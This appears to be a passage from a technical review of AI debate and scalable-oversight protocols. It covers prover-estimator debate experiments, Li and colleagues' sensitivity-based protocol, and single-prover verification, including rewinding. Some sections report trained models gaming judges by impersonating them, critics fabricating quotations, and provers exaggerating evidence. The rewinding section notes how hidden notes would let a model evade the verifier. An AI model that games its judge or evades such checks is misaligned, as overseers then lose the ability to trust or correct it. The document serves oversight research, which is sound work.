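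The larger models did no better. Their Brier scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The model with 8 billion parameters took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou include a sample debate by the model with 3 billion parameters. The first subclaim does not represent the main claim, and the next one has no direct connection to the first. The estimator gives a probability near 0.5 at every level, although its prompt contains the whole passage. Better probabilities alone would not have fixed this debate, because a correct verdict on an irrelevant subclaim does not help settle the claim above it.

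### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou argue that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They think the protocol's incentives can be right in equilibrium while ordinary training methods never reach it. They say four of the theory's assumptions failed: the estimator was not calibrated, the subclaims drifted, the prover did not adapt, and the judge's noisy feedback correlated only weakly with the truth. They add that none of this refutes the protocol.

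The limitations listed in the paper suggest simpler explanations. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the training directly rewarded the prover for splitting a claim sensibly. The judge's weak feedback is an even more basic problem, because a debater cannot learn to be right from rewards that have little to do with being right, whether or not anyone states probabilities. The failure at three model sizes is slight evidence against size being the only cause, but even the largest model was small, and changing the size did not address the judge's weak feedback.

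The abstract makes the stronger claim that agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. This is hard to reconcile with the prover's behaviour, which barely changed. If the prover had learned to exploit the estimator, its reward should have risen, at least for a while.

Guan and Hou name two baselines, a single model that answers directly and a recursive debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but they report no accuracy for either baseline or for the prover-estimator system. If the same models had learned something in ordinary recursive debate with the same judge, that would have pointed to the estimator's role as the problem, but if they had failed there too, the cause would more likely be something the two systems share.

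The researchers did not test obfuscation. They built no arguments with hidden flaws and measured nothing that would reveal one. Their system failed to learn even without any attempt at deception, so the experiment leaves open whether a trained estimator could be robust to obfuscated arguments.

Their plan for future work would separate these problems. The researchers would start with claims that a program can check, so that the labels are reliable. They would then collect subclaims from an untrained model and keep only those that follow from the claims above them. The estimator would train alone on these until its Brier score improved on new examples, and only after that would the two players train together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last. If an estimator still could not learn calibrated probabilities from reliable labels and sensible subclaims, that would be much stronger evidence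 of a structural problem.

### Earlier experiments with hidden texts

Debate had already been difficult to test on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and co-authors (2024), found that debate helped judges who could not read the story. Part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Kenton and co-authors (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic tasks in which the judge saw everything, and found smaller gains.

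*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes 2024 experiments in which researchers trained debaters on QuALITY against copies of themselves and trained the judge to be calibrated. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made the lone-adviser baseline easy to exploit. With the calibrated judge, debate was the only method in which more skilful debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. The debaters still argued for assigned answers and did not state how likely they thought each point was.

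### Training with a critic instead of an estimator

The strongest result for debate training comes from the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not state probabilities closed about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

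Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the opposing debater. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions after 30% of the training, and in almost all after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. These tricks did not develop when a critic took part, which shows why an opponent may be useful.

But the critic did not become honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because its reward was the share of the judge's votes against the solution. It pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to write fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the standard judge,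 although Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

In theory, an estimator minimizes its loss by agreeing with Alice when she is honest and her answer is true, whereas a critic has no comparable way to agree with her and lose little. This is a reason to try the estimator's role again with better models, despite Guan and Hou's result.

In two smaller experiments, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with access to the correct answers. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Stating probabilities resembles the classification task, so an estimator might avoid some of the difficulty of persuasion. But Bob learned to classify from correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions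 debate is meant to settle.

One of the critic's two prompts allows for flaws that the critic cannot find. It includes a warning that mistakes are hard to isolate and an instruction to point the judge to the part that deserves most attention instead of conceding. The critic ended up nitpicking just as it did with the other prompt. Competition mathematics is also poorly suited to studying obfuscation, because a model can often solve the problem again and compare the final answers without having to find a flaw in the argument.

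The evidence conflicts on whether the opponent has to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics helped no more than having no critic. They also cite a simulation that imitated training by selecting the best of many generated arguments. In that simulation, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In the theory of prover-estimator debate, Bob does have to keep learning, because if he stops adapting, he loses his guarantee as soon as Alice finds a bet he has not allowed for.

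Kenton and colleagues trained both players at the same time, with shared weights and a learning rate a quarter of the one used without a critic. To see whether the players were still improving, they matched each one against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The win rate alone would not have shown this, because it stays stable when both players improve equally fast. Guan and Hou could use the same check to tell whether an estimator has stopped learning or its opponent keeps getting harder to predict.

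### Who knows more than whom

Elasky and colleagues studied why a critic sometimes helps a judge and sometimes doesn't. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. On abstract puzzles, a critic raised the score by 14.0 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. On programming tasks, one pair of Qwen models gained 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt. Two other pairs changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

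In the successful pairs, unlike the others, the critic knew more than the judge, and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

The payoff for Bob, the estimator, compares his probability for a subclaim with the judge's own ruling, so the judge does not have to believe that probability and Bob gains nothing from sounding convincing. However much more Bob knows than the judge, he can still lose if Alice knows something about her subclaims that he doesn't.

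### What stated confidence is worth

Guan and Hou's estimates near 0.5 are direct evidence about a model in Bob's position, but the model was very weak. A larger experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tested people and models in the judge's position. It includes 507 decisions by people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The judges picked one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

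Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who heard only one adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, answered correctly about 50% of the time. Very confident answers after the debate were more reliable than the rest, and judges who started out less confident gained more from debate.

Models started from much higher accuracy and gained less consistently. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In group discussions among similar model judges, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when those with the right answer had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed on diverse panels.

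A useful confidence rating is still far from the probabilities that Bob needs. Suppose Bob gives 0.8 to every subclaim and 80% of them are true, so he gets a perfect result on a calibration test of all subclaims together. Half of the subclaims are long, and 70% of the long ones and 90% of the short ones are true. Alice can pick a long one each time, say that 0.8 is too high, and gain 0.1 on average.

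Testing a model on ordinary questions is a poor way to predict how well it would do as an estimator, because its opponent would learn to choose the questions on which the model's probabilities are worst.

### Getting a credence out of a language model

Brown-Cohen and Irving thought that following their protocol exactly might be too restrictive for a working training method, so they recommended keeping its main features instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues single out two of these features for future protocols, unequal roles for the debaters and explicit estimates of uncertainty.

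A language model can express such an estimate by writing a number, as the prompt asks, but Guan and Hou's small models sometimes failed to write a valid one. Researchers can also read the estimate from the probabilities with which the model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word. If the model has to answer "true" or "false", the probability it gives to "true" can serve as its credence. This method always produces a number, and training can adjust that number in very small steps. But the number may not reflect what the model would have concluded after reasoning at length.

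Researchers can also ask the same question many times, let the model reason each time, and count the answers. But detecting small doubts this way takes many samples. If a model would answer "true" 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that eight samples all come out "true", which would suggest complete certainty. If it would answer "false" 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one "false". When an argument has one hidden error among 100 subclaims, the appropriate doubt about each subclaim is also 1%.

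Repeated sampling can draw from a joint distribution over ten subclaims without anyone having to write down probabilities for all 1,024 combinations. Researchers can ask the model for a full list of ten true-or-false answers, instead of asking about one subclaim at a time, and each list is one draw from the distribution. If the evidence available to the model shows that exactly one subclaim is false, but not which one, the model could put a single "false" in a random place each time. The share of lists that mark the third subclaim true then gives its marginal probability. Training would have to reward the model for the whole list, because rewarding each answer separately would not train it to capture how the answers depend on each other.

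The order in which the prover and estimator learn also matters. Guan and Hou used five estimator updates per prover update, and they propose using many more and slowing the prover's learning. More updates help only if the estimator learns something from each one, and in their experiment it learned little even while the prover barely changed.

### Tests that could reveal a hidden flaw

Beth Barnes's call for a high standard of reliability with well-trained judges also changes how large an experiment must be. An experiment needs about 3,300 independent questions per method for a difference like the one between 72.6% and 74.7% in Kenton and colleagues' experiment to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But 29 debates are enough to show that a judge is right more than 90% of the time if the judge gets all of them right, because a judge with 90% accuracy would have less than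 a 5% chance of doing so.

By this standard, human judges who reach 57.6% after a debate are far from good enough, even though debate clearly helped them. These judges had no special training, and each read only one short debate. Barnes's proposal would show the best that careful people can achieve, which matters for a method that relies on human rulings at the end.

A shortage of good questions is another obstacle. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the researchers abandoned several collections of programming and mathematics problems because the machine-generated labels were often wrong. In other collections, their models already answered nearly every question correctly, which left little for debate to improve.

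Wrong labels particularly harm an estimator. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, Bob gets the best expected Brier score by giving a certainly true claim a probability of 0.9. With perfect labels, he would give the same probability to each of ten subclaims if he knew that one was false but not which one. Someone who saw ten estimates of 0.9 could not tell whether Bob suspected a hidden flaw or had learned to expect wrong labels.

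Jacob Pfau's "proof advice" questions would avoid much of this trouble, because anyone with the textbook can check whether the proof uses a given theorem. Pfau expects models to apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to tasks that are harder to check, such as deciding which experiment to run next. He sees the practical question as how much debate training it takes to make that transfer more reliable.

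His questions are about honest arguments, but testing Bob's defence against obfuscation requires false arguments with a flaw that the experimenters know and neither debater can find. Arguments about the factors of a product of two large primes meet this requirement. The experimenters choose the primes, so they know which of ten intervals contains the smaller one. If it is equally likely to be in each interval, Bob should give a probability of 0.9 to "no factor here" for each interval, and 0 to the claim that none of the ten contains a factor. The experimenters could then check both numbers and see whether a trained Alice still finds a winning bet.

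## July to October 2026: protocols that need no stated probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs to state probabilities that Alice cannot beat, and the estimator that Guan and Hou trained never learned to state good ones. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who had all worked on the corrected prover-estimator paper, published a protocol in which Bob states no probabilities. Alice has to say which of her subclaims are true. Bob either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors or draws one subclaim at random for the debate to pursue. He does not need to know which subclaims are true.

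### The moves

The organisers again fix the number of splits d, the rule that combines the answers to the subclaims, and a limit ρ. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Each split then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and states for each one whether it is true. Under the combination rule, these answers must give the answer she has already stated for the current claim. If they don't, she loses at once.
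2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she also loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the next topic, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After the last split, the judge rules on the claim that is left. Alice wins if the ruling agrees with her answer.

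Alice commits herself to more here than in prover-estimator debate. If one of three drug trials failed, she now has to say so.

The subclaims must also settle the claim above them. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check this, and Alice loses if she proposes a split that fails the check. A careful judge would have stopped the sample debate from Guan and Hou's experiment at this check, because its first subclaim did not represent the main claim. Subtler mismatches could pass, such as the shifting meaning of "the iceberg" in the human debates of 2020.

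### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose an AI agent has written a social-science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do and 33 do not. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 positive answers are false. Bob then has at least a 17/66 chance, about 1 in 4, of finding a false answer by drawing one of the 66 papers at random, without reading any of them first. He ignores the other 33 because false answers about those could not have helped her.

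With ρ set to 4, Alice cannot claim fewer than 66 papers. If she claimed 65, then 16 errors would overturn the majority, and the sensitivity would be 65/16, or 4.06. If she claimed 50, one error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding that error. Claiming more support than she needs doesn't help her either. If she claims all 99 papers and the assumption is not justified, at least 50 of her answers are false, and Bob's draw exposes her more than half the time.

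The limit also affects true claims. Suppose 55 papers support the assumption, so Alice's conclusion is right. The honest count has a sensitivity of 55/6, or 9.2, so she loses if she reports it. She does better by falsely counting 11 more papers as supporting the assumption. Her total is then 66, and Bob catches her in only one debate out of six. To defend the false answer "no", she would have to say that 66 papers don't support the assumption. Only 44 don't, so 22 of her answers would be false, and Bob would catch her in one debate out of three. Training would therefore still push her towards the right conclusion, but it would also teach her to exaggerate the evidence for it. The guarantee of honest play doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when Alice has an honest argument below the limit.

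### The linear program and its dual

For majority votes, Bob can simply count. For other rules, he needs fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which a split is stable. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the result. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive set. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a problem in which one maximises or minimises a sum under conditions that are also sums:

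- Give every sensitive set B a weight w_B of at least 0.
- For every subclaim i, the weights of the sets that contain i may add up to at most 1.
- Make the total of all the weights as large as possible.

For the 99 papers, one can spread the weight evenly over all sets of 17. Each paper is in 17/66 of these sets, so the total weight can be as large as 66/17, or about 3.88.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution value. Here the dual gives weights to the subclaims instead of the sets:

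- Give every subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0.
- For every sensitive set B, the weights of the subclaims in B must add up to at least 1.
- Make the total of all the weights as small as possible.

A weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 papers, and 0 for the others, meets these conditions, because every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66. The total is again 66/17. No dual total can be below a total from the first program, since

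Σ w_B ≤ Σ w_B × (sum of t_i over i in B) = Σ t_i × (sum of w_B over the sets containing i) ≤ Σ t_i

so two totals that are equal must both be optimal.

Bob draws each subclaim with probability t_i divided by the total, which is 1/66 for each of the 66 papers. The probabilities differ when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a regulator should approve a drug if it is safe and at least two of three trials found that it works, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. The drug's safety alone is a sensitive set, and so is any pair of trials. The best weights are 1 for safety and 1/2 for each trial, with a total of 2.5, so Bob draws safety with probability 0.4 and each trial with probability 0.2. He catches Alice 40% of the time if the drug is unsafe, and also 40% of the time if two of the trials failed. If he drew all four subclaims equally often, he would catch the lie about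 safety only 25% of the time.

When Alice says that a ten-step proof fails because step seven is false, the only sensitive set is step seven, so Bob always picks that step.

The same number limited Bob's lies in prover-estimator debate. There, a dishonest Bob could say that a random 17 of the 66 papers were wrong, giving each paper a 74% probability of being right and the conclusion a probability of 0. The weights of the first program, suitably scaled, give the joint distribution that best hides such a lie from an honest Alice. The weights of the dual give Bob's best way to search for a lie when Alice is dishonest.

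### Why Bob's draw finds a false answer

The proof follows one false answer down the tree. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered incorrectly.

B contains at least one subclaim, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have combined to give the correct answer to the claim. B is also sensitive, because reversing Alice's answers on B makes all her answers correct and changes the result. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, by the condition in the dual. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, since Bob did not object. Bob therefore draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend a wrong answer in the next round.

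After d splits, the chance that she has to defend a false answer to the judge is at least 1/ρ^d. She cannot lower this chance, because failing a check would only make her lose earlier.

An honest Alice with a true answer always wins, because all her answers are true and the judge agrees with her whichever subclaim Bob draws. As in prover-estimator debate, she needs an argument whose sensitivity stays below the limit at every split, and she must be able to answer every subclaim.

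With ρ = 4 and three splits, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. About 190 debates on the same question raise this chance to 95%, and the judge rules once in each debate. If each split has 99 subclaims, the full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 claims.

In theory, a single loss in 190 debates shows that Alice was wrong, because an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. This would not work with a judge who makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong at random about 1% of claims, an honest Alice gets through 190 debates without a loss only 15% of the time. The organisers would have to compare rates of losing instead, which are about 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 800 debates. Repetition does not help if the judge has a systematic bias in Alice's favour.

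The protocol handles obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument whose sensitivity exceeds a set limit. Alice's claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048 has a sensitivity of 10. With a limit of 4, she loses at the first split without anyone having to find a factor. If the limit were 10, she could continue, and Bob would again have to guess the right interval at every split. Long true arguments in which every step is needed also lose, so Beth Barnes's objection applies to this protocol too.

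### Compared with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols cover the problems for which Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims. They differ in what the debaters do and in how strong the guarantees are.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice states | Subclaims, and whether Bob's figure is too high or too low | Subclaims, and an answer to each |
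| Bob states | A probability for every combination of answers | An objection, or the subclaim he has drawn |
| Who picks the next topic | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over many questions | For each question |
| Solution of the game | Stackelberg equilibrium | Dominant strategies |
| Difference in reward between true and false answers | About 1/ρ^(d+1) | At least 1/ρ^d |

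The last row assumes that the reward in the newer protocol is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the difference is at least 1/64, compared with about 1/256 for prover-estimator debate.

The guarantee of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average, because Bob's probabilities have to be right only over a mix of questions. In the newer protocol, the randomness is in Bob's draw, so each repetition of a debate about the same question gives him a new chance to find the false answer. This makes it possible to reach a verdict on a particular answer.

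Knowing more than Bob also doesn't help Alice here, although it could win her bets in prover-estimator debate. She can choose which answers to make false, but any set of false answers that supports a false conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing Bob's draw. The protocol therefore doesn't require debaters of equal ability, or a Bob who can see Alice's thoughts.

Bob also needs much less computation. With ten subclaims, the dual has at most 1,023 conditions, one for each non-empty set of subclaims that might be sensitive. The estimator in the proof of prover-estimator debate needed about 7 × 10^20 gates for ten subclaims and four splits. The number of sets doubles with each additional subclaim, so Bob could not list them all for 99 papers, but a majority vote has the simple solution given above. For a rule without such a solution, each claim would have to be split into only a few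 subclaims.

An ordinary computer program could do Bob's part, which consists of a calculation and a random draw, so only Alice would need training. Li and colleagues argue that training is far more stable and tractable when each player has a dominant strategy than when one player must keep adapting to the other. However, they report no experiment, and two of the problems in Guan and Hou's experiment would still need to be solved. Alice would have to learn to split claims sensibly, and the judge would have to rule reliably.

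Drawing at random is not a dominant strategy for Bob if he knows which of Alice's answers is false, because he would win more often by picking that one. Organisers could safely let him do this, because an honest Alice wins whatever he picks.

### No protocol can do much better with questions alone

Li and colleagues also proved that any method of checking such an argument requires asking the judge on the order of ρ^d questions. The proof compares two situations. In one, the argument is sound and Alice presents it honestly. In the other, Alice says the same things, but the judge would answer enough of the final questions differently to reverse the conclusion. A checker can notice the difference only by asking one of the questions whose answer has changed.

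The first linear program shows how to choose these changes so that they are hard to find. For the papers, one picks 17 of the 66 at random, so each paper is picked with probability 17/66. If the same construction is used at each of d splits, a checker who asks m questions finds a changed answer with probability at most m/ρ^d. With three splits and ρ = 4 at each, a checker who always accepts sound arguments and accepts false ones at most 5% of the time needs at least 0.95 × 64 questions, which rounds up to 61. The 190 debates above are about three times this minimum.

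The theorem assumes that the final questions are all different. If ten steps of an argument ended in the same question, a single ruling would settle all of them. The theorem also takes the tree of subclaims as given, so finding a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion can still reduce the number of questions.

Another assumption is that human judgement is a black box, which debaters and checkers can query but not inspect. When a computation can be inspected, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof of this classical result, IP = PSPACE, needs every step of the computation in explicit form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could work for human judgement, because someone would have to read the code that implements that judgement.

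The theorem treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts the questions they both ask. Counting both matters because other protocols save the judge's time by giving Bob more work. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge rules on a single step, but Bob must be able to check the whole written argument, which in the example has 970,299 final claims. The theorem does not cover a Bob who already knows some of the answers or can work them out without asking.

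An actual Bob would know a great deal that the protocol doesn't use. Even if he is certain that Alice's conclusion is false but cannot say why, his draw still has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding the error at each split. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could accept more sensitive arguments by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by letting him exploit the limits of what she can compute. Brown-Cohen attempted such a protocol in 2024 with planted questions, and Barnes had hoped for one too. The new theorem doesn't rule one out, but it implies that asking the judge random questions will not be enough.

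### One prover and no opponent

If Bob needs no knowledge, a verifier can take over his part. Chen and colleagues had already presented single-prover protocols in July 2026 to avoid assuming that two AI models are equally capable or that one of them is truthful.

Classical single-prover protocols, such as the one for IP = PSPACE, do not extend to computations that use people's answers to questions. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2025 result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every such computation. If the result depends on each of a million human answers being right, a verifier must check all of them. An efficient single-prover protocol therefore requires some special structure in the computation or the human answers.

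One such structure is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 human answers and ε is 10%. If Alice reports a false result, more than 100 of the answers she relied on must be wrong, so the verifier can find one by checking a small random sample. The simplest version of the protocol goes as follows:

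1. Alice runs the whole computation and writes down every question with its answer.
2. She sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short string that fixes its contents. She cannot change an entry later without breaking the cryptography.
3. She proves, with an existing cryptographic method, that the answers on the list lead to her result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 20 in this example. Alice reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions.

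If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most 1/e², or about 13.5%. The verifier can lower this chance by repeating the protocol.

Without step 3, Alice could submit a list of correct answers that has nothing to do with her result. Without step 2, she could make up the answers after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

### How robustness relates to ρ

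If a computation is ε-robust, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Li and colleagues show this by giving each of the ℓ human answers an equal weight of 1/(εℓ), so that the weights add up to 1/ε. Equal weights are often inefficient. For the 99 papers, a verifier who samples all of them equally has a 17% chance (17/99) per question of catching a false conclusion. Drawing from the 66 supporting papers, as Bob does, raises that chance to 26%.

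The difference can be much larger. Suppose a drug should be approved if it is safe and most of 99 studies found that it works. Suppose also that all 99 did. One wrong answer about safety reverses the decision, so the computation tolerates no errors among its 100 answers. Spot checks would therefore take more questions than asking everything once. But the computation's sensitivity is only 1 + 99/50, or 2.98. Bob would ask about safety one time in three and about the studies otherwise, and he would catch a false conclusion at least a third of the time.

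Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because human judgement is error-prone and a result that depends on every answer means little. Yet one of their motivating examples is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. This requirement is a conjunction, so one bad passage among 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable.

They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against people's random mistakes, but it can make a lying prover harder to catch. With redundancy, a smaller share of the answers has to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which is also why nine studies per step made the ten-step argument less stable.

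The sensitivity and robustness conditions also belong to different kinds of debate. Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, and Alice must carry out all of it, much as in doubly-efficient debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she splits only the claims that Bob draws.

### Answers that follow a polynomial

A third protocol by Chen and colleagues does not require robustness and asks the judge only one question, but the judge's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. Alice encodes her list of questions as a polynomial G and her list of answers as a polynomial F. If O is the polynomial that describes the judge, then F(u) should equal O(G(u)) for every number u. The verifier commits Alice to F and G, chooses u at random from a very large range of numbers, asks the judge for O(G(u)), and compares the result with F(u). Two different polynomials of low degree have the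 same value at only a few points, so even a single false answer among millions will almost certainly make F(u) differ from O(G(u)).

G(u) is usually not one of Alice's questions, or any question that somebody might ask. A computer can extend a database to such points by a standard method, so the protocol suits computations that look things up in a fixed database. But a person can't answer a question that doesn't correspond to any sentence. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards judges whose answers a simple machine-learning model could learn.

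### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with the ability to rewind an AI model. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one, and the model will not remember the first question. The verifier can have Alice work out her full list of questions and answers. He then saves her state and requests each entry he wants from that same state. Her answer to one request cannot depend on the others, so the list is effectively fixed even though she never sends it. Cross-examination in the human debates of 2020 relied on the same idea.

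The protocol again requires ε-robustness, and the judge answers on the order of 1/ε questions. The table compares the four single-prover protocols. In its first row, k is the number of levels in the computation at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

| Protocol | Condition | Questions to the judge | Holds against a prover with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | ε-robust | About k/ε, up to logarithmic factors | Yes |
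| Chen and colleagues, with hashing | ε-robust | 2/ε | No |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial judge | Answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 | No |
| Guan and colleagues | ε-robust | Of the order of 1/ε | Yes, if the verifier can rewind it |

Guan and colleagues cite recent results produced by AI systems as a reason to avoid cryptography. The results are still under review but, if correct, would make the elliptic-curve problem that many cryptographic systems rely on easier to solve. A method for supervising powerful AI systems is safer if it does not depend on problems that those systems may learn to solve.

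They also tested their protocol on pictures of handwritten digits, with the kind of judge that Irving and colleagues used in 2018, a classifier that is given only six pixels. The full computation runs the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from one picture, checks each time whether it detects a particular digit, and takes the majority answer. Across 50 pictures, the verifier queried the classifier a median of about 76 times, whether the full computation used 256 queries or 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was at most 1 in 2^40, about one in a trillion.

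The chance can be this small with 76 questions only if about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, so the majorities in this experiment were wide. With a vote of 50 to 49, the verifier would have had to check nearly everything. The experiment doesn't show how often real questions have such wide majorities. No model tried to deceive the verifier, because the prover was a program that followed the protocol.

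Compared with the time needed to simply run the computation, the prover took about 60 times as long in the largest computations, while the verifier took 12% as long after a one-time preparation. The number of questions, which matters more for human judges than either figure, hardly grew.

Rewinding requires full control over the machine that runs the model. If the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset, it can look up earlier questions and adjust its answers, and the guarantee no longer holds.
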